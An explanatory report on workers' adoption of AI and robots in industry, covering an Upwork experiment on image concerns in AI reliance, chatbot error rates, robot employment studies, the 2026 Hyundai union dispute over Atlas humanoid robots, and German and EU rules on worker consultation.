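In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) measured whether being watched changes how people use AI, which the detergent study didn't do. The field experiment involved 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. In July 2025, Almog hired them for a 30-minute job at $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". After each choice, the worker saw an AI recommendation and, if it differed, could keep the original answer or switch. Everyone knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

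Workers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them, and that 30% would get a second job at double pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The instructions said that the scores should depend only on how accurate each worker would be in the same AI-assisted task.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
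|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% (not significant) |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Over 50 pictures, workers whose AI use was visible switched about two fewer times and made one to two more errors. They did not become better at choosing when to switch. The AI was more accurate than any worker alone, so most would have done better by switching more often, and visibility made their under-reliance worse.

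All the workers saw the same AI and the same description of it, so opacity cannot explain the difference. Almog attributes it to image concerns, meaning worries about how relying on AI makes a person look. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever the AI is more likely to be right than they are. If an evaluator penalises switching, the worker should switch only when the gain in accuracy is larger than the penalty.

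The estimate of the penalty comes from a later part of the experiment, in which 93 rehired workers scored others' profiles. Each percentage point of accuracy added about one point to a profile's score, and each percentage point of AI use took off 0.36. Suppose a worker is 60% sure of an answer and the AI is right 85% of the time. Switching to the AI's answer would add about 25 points to the expected score for accuracy but take off 36 for AI use, so the worker would score better on average by not switching. With this AI and this penalty, switching raises the expected score only when the worker is less than 49% sure.

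The evaluators' penalty may not be pure prejudice. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less was probably right more often unaided. Unaided accuracy matters less in a job where the AI will be available again, but an evaluator could still take it as a sign of ability.

Workers seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. When choosing a trait for their public feedback, 25.8% of those whose feedback might reveal their AI use chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the others. The instructions had reminded the first group that heavy AI use might worry employers, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Half of the first group also learned that the specialist already knew of their good record, but this made no difference to how much they used AI.

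### Would factory operators react the same way?

Almog thinks the effect could be larger in ordinary workplaces, where people are less sure how managers will judge them. But the freelancers were competing for a stranger's contract, whereas an operator may have worked with the same supervisor for ten years and have colleagues or a union to turn to. A sentence about a worker's good record does little to reproduce that kind of relationship.

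A supervisor may also want people to use the AI. In the detergent factories, managers complained that operators ignored the existing tools, so an operator there might worry more about being seen to reject advice. Being watched could then lead operators to rely on the AI too much, as obedience might at the Chinese petrochemical company. The experiment is good evidence that people change how they use AI when someone is watching, but whether factory operators would use it more or less probably depends on what the supervisor rewards.

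To find inspectors who accept too many of the AI's wrong labels, a plant has to record when each inspector accepts or overrides the AI. If supervisors can see those records, inspectors may start making the decisions that look best. Reporting the figures by shift instead of by person would reduce this pressure, but it would also hide who needs training.

### Wrong answers from newer tools

Measured results from language-model tools in daily use on the shop floor are hard to find. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) comes close, with tests of a safety-training chatbot for workers on a manual mill, a lathe and a collaborative robot. The version its developers selected for deployment, which looks up passages before it answers, got 86.66% of expert-checked questions right, at half a cent and about ten seconds per question. About one answer in seven or eight was wrong, which is a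 lot for someone asking whether it is safe to reach into a machine. These figures measure the chatbot's answers, not whether workers had fewer accidents.

Long instructions are harder to get right than single answers. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that a document with many parts can easily contain an error even if each part is probably correct. If each step of a ten-step repair has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole procedure is right is:

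0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Even at 99% per step, about one procedure in ten would contain an error.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts in a test with 134 industrial decision-makers. Each person used one of the tools for three increasingly complex tasks. The chatbot reduced mental workload overall and saved time on the easier tasks, but both benefits shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither tool was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions. Their caution is sensible, but most of them were managers in a test scenario, and a beginner alone on a night shift may have nothing else to consult.

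Over-reliance is a particular danger for beginners, whom the detergent assistant was expected to help most. Kernan Freire and colleagues note that an expert may spot an invented answer that a novice would miss. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) lists invented faults and fading expertise among the risks of using language models in maintenance, but does not measure either.

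An experiment outside factories suggests how a beginner could pick up an AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Participants who got this advice without a warning misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 4% for participants without AI. In a second phase, the two groups' error rates were 24% and 6%, which suggests that the first group had picked up the AI's bias. Warning participants that the AI could make mistakes hardly reduced errors at first (32%), but lowered them to 15% in the second phase.

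An AI assistant can also make experts perform worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings overall, but the best employees answered more slowly in some parts of the conversation, and more of their customers had to get in touch again. Customer service is very different from running a filling machine, but if the pattern carries over, the operators whose knowledge fills the assistant would gain least from using it and would have one more reason not to contribute.

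## Robots in British factories and at Hyundai

The detergent operators and the American freelancers mostly decided for themselves how to deal with an AI tool. Factory workers can also act together, through a union or an elected works council. Questionnaires record what individuals think, at no cost to them. Workers who strike lose wages, but a strike is also a bargaining tactic. The evidence on robots includes surveys in Britain and elsewhere and a dispute at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor.

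### Cobots and British manufacturing workers

Most industrial robots work behind fences. A collaborative robot, or cobot, can share a space with people because it limits its force or slows and stops when somebody comes near. The international specification for cobots, ISO/TS 15066, includes a formula for how close a person may come before the robot has to start stopping:

distance = 1.6 × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + braking distance + safety margin

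The 1.6 is a walking speed in metres per second. As an invented example, suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, and travels 0.2 metres while braking. In that half second a person covers 0.8 metres and the robot covers 0.3, so the person must be at least 1.1 metres away, plus the margin, when the robot starts to react. An engineer can show workers this calculation and then demonstrate the stop, so information can reduce the fear of injury.

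*Workplace 4.0* (Leesakul, Oostveen and colleagues, 2022) studied attitudes to cobots and other digital tools in British manufacturing. The team, from the universities of Nottingham and Cranfield, first interviewed 15 experts between May 2019 and July 2020: five lawyers, four consultants, three manufacturers, two technologists and a researcher in robot ethics. Some knew little about factories, so the interviewers asked about "the workplace" in general. As in the 2019 European survey, the views on operators came mainly from people who were not operators.

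The team then surveyed employees to find out whether the experts' opinions were widely shared. The respondents were a subset of 313 British manufacturing employees, some of whom used digital tools at work. The survey was open to operators, technicians, inspectors, engineers, managers and chief executives. The team recruited respondents through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, which probably reaches fewer press operators than office staff.

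Leesakul and colleagues conclude that job displacement, employees' acceptance, trust and privacy are among the main challenges. They recommend redesigning work to give people a larger role instead of replacing them.

They also explain why they did not use the technology acceptance model, the most popular theory in this field. The model predicts whether people will use a technology from how useful and easy to use they think it is, and researchers have mostly applied it to products that people are free to refuse. An operator whose employer installs a cobot at the next station has no such choice. Operators with a low opinion of the cobot may complain or file a grievance, and their opinion may not show up in usage figures.

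Smaller studies cited by Leesakul and colleagues suggest that concerns differ by position. In a workshop with 100 industry professionals who used cobots or were considering them, lack of knowledge was the main barrier, followed by workers' acceptance, cost and regulation. In interviews with three industrial workers and two heads of department, the workers worried about their safety beside robots and about losing their jobs, while the department heads worried about unclear regulation. Five people are too few to represent an industry, but the difference is plausible because department heads are responsible for compliance, while workers are the ones near the machines.

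### Favourable answers and fears in the same survey

Workers often have both favourable views and fears about AI. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reports on an OECD survey of 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, including Britain. About four in five of those who used AI said it had improved their performance, and about three in five said they enjoyed their work more. But about three in five workers worried about losing their job to AI within ten years.

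These answers are consistent, because the first two concern the worker's present job and the third concerns whether that job will exist. A welder may be glad that a cobot lifts the heavy parts but expect the next model to do the welding, and so may fear the cobot more as it improves. In Morikawa's survey of Japan's machinery industry, four in five respondents wanted more AI and robots at work, but that is likewise little guide to how they would react to a plan to replace them.

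The favourable answers come from people who had used the technology, so they deserve at least as much weight as predictions from people who had not. But as in Morikawa's survey, people who had already lost their jobs are missing from the sample.

### How realistic is the fear of job loss?

Estimates of how many jobs are at risk depend heavily on method. Leesakul and colleagues cite Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs in the United States could be automated within 10 to 20 years, and Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's estimate of 9%, which takes account of differences between people in the same occupation.

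In an invented example, 20 of 100 inspectors only check parts, while the other 80 also adjust machines and train colleagues. A method that classifies whole occupations could count all 100 jobs as automatable because checking parts is the typical task, whereas a method that looks at each person's tasks would count about 20. Neither figure is a forecast of redundancies, since a firm may automate a task and keep the worker, or not automate it because the robot costs too much.

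Studies of robots already installed in factories are more informative. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Workers already employed in affected firms had more stable jobs than before, often because they took over new tasks in the same plant. Young people entering the labour market were hurt most, because manufacturers hired fewer of them.

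The German result suggests that a factory can lose many jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire. It also means that a survey of current employees will miss the people who lose most. All these studies cover older robots, mostly fixed arms that weld, paint or lift. A robot that can move between tasks might replace a larger part of a person's job. The evidence on AI itself is weaker. The American census study linked AI to lower employment in plants, but its method was very uncertain.

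### Hyundai's plan for Atlas

Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that develops the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026 the group presented the production version at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas. According to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026), the group plans to mass-produce humanoid robots in the US state of Georgia and use them in its car factory there.

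The factory, Metaplant America, is due to start using Atlas in 2028. 虎嗅网's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the robots will first put parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Hyundai wants to start trying them on parts assembly around 2030.

Later in the year the plan became more specific. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reports that the group wants to use about 25,000 Atlas robots on Hyundai and Kia lines worldwide over the next few years. For comparison, the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea has just under 40,000 members.

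Whether the robots will be ready on time is uncertain. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a March 2026 survey by Siemens and Wuppertal researchers, checked 324 general-purpose AI models for controlling robots against 149 requirements for industrial use, such as safety, reaction speed and cost of integration. Even the best model met only a fraction of them. But the field is moving so fast that the survey is a poor guide to 2028, and sorting parts would not need everything required of a complete industrial product.

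### The union's case and the company's

The union responded on 22 January 2026. In an internal letter quoted in Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), it warned of "employment shocks" and said that no robot using new technology would enter the workplace without an agreement between the union and management.

The union's main argument was about cost. It pointed out that three workers earning 100 million won each cost 300 million won a year, while a robot needs only maintenance once the company has bought it (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). The newspaper gives a financial-sector estimate of about 200 million won ($130,000) for one Atlas robot.

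How strong this argument is depends on how much work the robot does, which nobody outside the company can yet check. Leaving out maintenance and electricity, the estimated price gives the following payback times:

| Work that one robot replaces | Saving per year | Time to recover the price |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 300 million won | 8 months |
| One worker | 100 million won | 2 years |
| Half of one worker's job | 50 million won | 4 years |

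The union has a commercial reason to fear job losses in all three cases, since even four years is short for factory equipment. Real costs would be higher because integration also takes money and time.

The union also fears that workers will lose income even if they keep their jobs. According to 虎嗅网, the union expects robots to reduce overtime and working hours, which would lower pay that depends on hours worked, so it asked for a fixed monthly salary for some workers. A hypothetical employee who works 40 normal hours and 10 overtime hours at one and a half times the normal rate earns the equivalent of 55 normal hours' pay. If a robot takes over the overtime, the employee keeps the job but loses 15 of those 55 hours' pay, or 27%.

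Korean workers also fear that production, investment and hiring will move to Hyundai's American plant, even if no humanoid ever enters a Korean one. The plant, Metaplant America, started with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, roughly one robot for every two people, whereas a traditional car factory has about one for every seven. Hyundai plans to raise its capacity to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028.

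At CES on 5 January, before the union's letter, Hyundai's vice chairman, Jang Jaehoon, said that the robots would take over dangerous and repetitive tasks that people do not want and would create new kinds of work. New work is plausible, since somebody has to train and repair the robots. But it does not remove the union's fear, because the new jobs may be fewer, need other skills or be in Georgia.

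Management also argues that the company must adopt the technology to remain competitive. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that Hyundai's operating profit fell by 30.8% in the first quarter of 2026, after the United States introduced tariffs, while Chinese carmakers were growing quickly. If Hyundai loses sales to more automated rivals, its workers could lose their jobs even if the company installs no robots in their plant. This is a serious argument for automation, but it does not settle who should bear the cost, which is what the two sides were bargaining about.

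### Was it a strike against robots?

The union added "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to its demands for the 2026 wage talks. It also wanted higher pay, a bonus worth 30% of net profit and a later retirement age. On 24 June, 34,371 of its 39,668 members voted to strike (양, 2026, *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*). From 13 to 15 July, each shift stopped work two hours early.

Many reports described this as a strike against humanoid robots, but Hyundai said in a statement in Ars Technica's *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks* (2026) that the union's demands centred on pay, bonuses and retirement. It said the possible use of robots in Korean plants was not part of the discussions.

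The company was right that the strike was mainly about pay. Even 虎嗅网, whose headline describes a battle between humans and humanoid robots, notes that the main disputes were over pay, profit-sharing and retirement. The strike vote covered all the demands, so the 86.65% figure does not measure opposition to Atlas. But the company's statement was narrow, because a union can bargain over job guarantees before an employer has a date for installing anything. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) later described new technology as one of the key issues that delayed an agreement.

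By 21 August, strikes had stopped each shift for a total of 60 hours, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources cited in Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put the loss at 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. Lee gives a lower figure of more than 1 trillion won. Most of the dispute was about issues other than robots, so neither figure measures the cost of opposition to them.

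### What the agreement contains

Management and the union reached a tentative agreement on 25 August 2026. The table compares it with the main demands.

| Issue | What the union wanted | What the reported agreement contains |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | No robot without the union's agreement | The company shares information, and both sides respond jointly to changes |
| Jobs | Guaranteed employment and conditions as AI arrives | 500 new technical workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
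| Pay that depends on hours | A fixed monthly salary for some workers | No such change |
| Retirement | At 65 instead of 60 | At 65 if the law changes |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |

*현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) gives the fullest account of the clause on technology. The company and the union both accept that AI-controlled machines and robotics are essential to the company's competitiveness. The company will share its progress on new businesses and technologies, and work with the union on productivity and on reforming workplace rules. In January the union had called Atlas unwelcome in any circumstances, which was probably in part an opening bid.

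None of the published accounts mentions a veto over robots or a promise that nobody will lose their job to one. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe the agreement as a compromise that trades the pace of the factory's transformation against job security. The reported terms only partly support this description, because they set no limit on how fast Hyundai can automate.

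The 500 new workers are the most concrete protection. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), a far-left attack on the union's leaders, reports that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade, but not how many were lost to automation. By that figure, the new posts would replace only about one in twenty of the lost jobs. Hiring is still a sensible union demand if the German pattern holds, because robots there mostly reduced the number of jobs open to newcomers.

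The members approved the agreement on 31 August with 61.55% of the votes cast (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*). Since 8,472 members did not vote, only 48.4% of the whole membership backed it. The vote was on the entire package, and some opponents may have wanted more money.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Hyundai has continued with its plans. The centre in Georgia where Atlas trains for factory work began a pilot in June and was fully operating by September. In October, Tsai (2026) reported in *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production* that the group was speeding up its plans to mass-produce and sell the robot and had set up a team to run its robotics strategy. Boston Dynamics and the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries will test Atlas in chip production from 2027, according to 권 (2026) in *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장*.

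Hyundai has not announced a date for introducing Atlas at its Korean plants. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* that, according to the company, any expansion beyond Georgia will depend on production conditions and be discussed with workers' representatives. A Korean labour law that took effect in 2026 strengthens the union's position by allowing collective bargaining over company decisions that could substantially change working conditions. The union can raise the issue again in the next round of talks in 2027, before the first planned use of Atlas in Georgia.

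### A risk that explanations cannot remove

The Hyundai union fears that the robot will work well, so opacity matters less to it than to an inspector who fears that the model is wrong. In its calculation about three workers' wages, the union assumes that the machine is reliable, and none of its reported demands concerned how Atlas reaches its decisions.

If Atlas could clearly and correctly explain every movement, people working next to it might feel safer, and engineers could correct its faults sooner. But three workers would still cost 300 million won, so the company would have the same reason to replace them. The threat to jobs might even grow, because a robot that engineers can easily understand and correct is easier to install at more stations.

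A guarantee of employment, a fixed salary or paid retraining would reduce the loss itself. The effect of telling workers about the company's plans depends on what those plans are. If the company wants robots only for sorting parts, workers who learn this may stop fearing for the assembly line. If it plans to replace the assembly line as well, telling them will confirm their fears but also give them time to bargain or retrain.

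### Works councils in Germany

German workers have some rights that do not depend on a strike. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council like the one at the X-ray factory. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board with an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The law bars the council itself from calling a strike.

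The courts apply "designed to monitor" to any technology that can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends. An inspection system that logs which inspector overrode the AI would normally count, and so could a robot whose cameras record the people around it. But in January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT, because they used it through private accounts that the employer could not see into.

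The council's rights over job losses are weaker. If an employer with more than 20 eligible employees plans a major change, such as fundamentally new production methods, it must inform the council and negotiate over whether and how to proceed. The conciliation board cannot forbid the change, but it can usually impose a social plan that sets compensation such as severance pay.

A German works council could therefore delay a humanoid robot more easily over its cameras than over the jobs it replaces. In practice, a council can use its stronger right over the cameras to get concessions on jobs, because the employer needs its signature. Since 2021 the Act has also allowed a council that has to assess an AI system to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense, so the council depends less on the company's account of the technology.

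### What EU law adds

An EU directive from 1989 requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on how new technology will affect health and safety. Two newer laws cover AI and machines that learn.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that make decisions about promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or assign tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. A model that only detects cracks in castings is not in this group, but one that also ranks the inspectors probably is. Because this duty does not require employers to get workers' agreement, it gives workers much less power than the German rule on monitoring.

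This duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws regulate.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a continually learning system that recognises a person and stops a cobot. Manufacturers can't certify these functions alone and must have an independent body assess them. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that no longer changes after training.

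The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep a machine's learning within the limits considered in their risk assessment. Where relevant, a machine that learns and acts with some autonomy must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. This is close to a legal duty to explain, but its purpose is safety, and it gives workers no say in whether the machine replaces them.

| Rule | What it covers | What workers get | Start |
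|---|---|---|---|
| German Works Constitution Act, monitoring | Technology that can monitor staff | A works council must agree, or a board decides | In force |
| German Works Constitution Act, major changes | New production methods, large job cuts | Negotiation and usually a social plan | In force |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI at work | Information before use | 2 December 2027 for employment uses |
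| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety functions that learn | An independent check of the machine | 20 January 2027 |

British workers are outside this system. In a British firm with at least 50 employees, the employer usually has no duty to set up formal information and consultation arrangements unless enough staff ask for them.

### Does consultation change acceptance or results?

The available evidence favours consulting workers, but most of it is correlational. In the OECD survey, workers whose employers consulted them or their representatives about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Employers who consult may also pay better, train more or choose more helpful systems, and workers who like their employer may be more likely to remember being consulted.

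Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2021), in *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice*, studied technology use rather than opinions in more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and to use AI to analyse data. This is evidence that organised workers do not generally keep new technology out, and it agrees with the American census study, where unionised plants used slightly more AI than similar plants. It does not show that representatives cause firms to automate, because firms with higher labour costs, for example, may have both stronger representation and more reason to buy robots.

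The German X-ray line and the detergent plants both reported greater acceptance after involving workers, but neither case had a comparison group.

The Hyundai agreement has not yet been properly tested. It ended the strikes, but a pay rise alone would have done the same if pay was the main obstacle. The promise to share information will matter when Hyundai sets a date for the first Atlas in a Korean plant. A better test would compare similar plants that introduce the same robot, some after negotiating job guarantees and others after only informing their staff. It would record transfers, pay, accidents and output as well as opinions.
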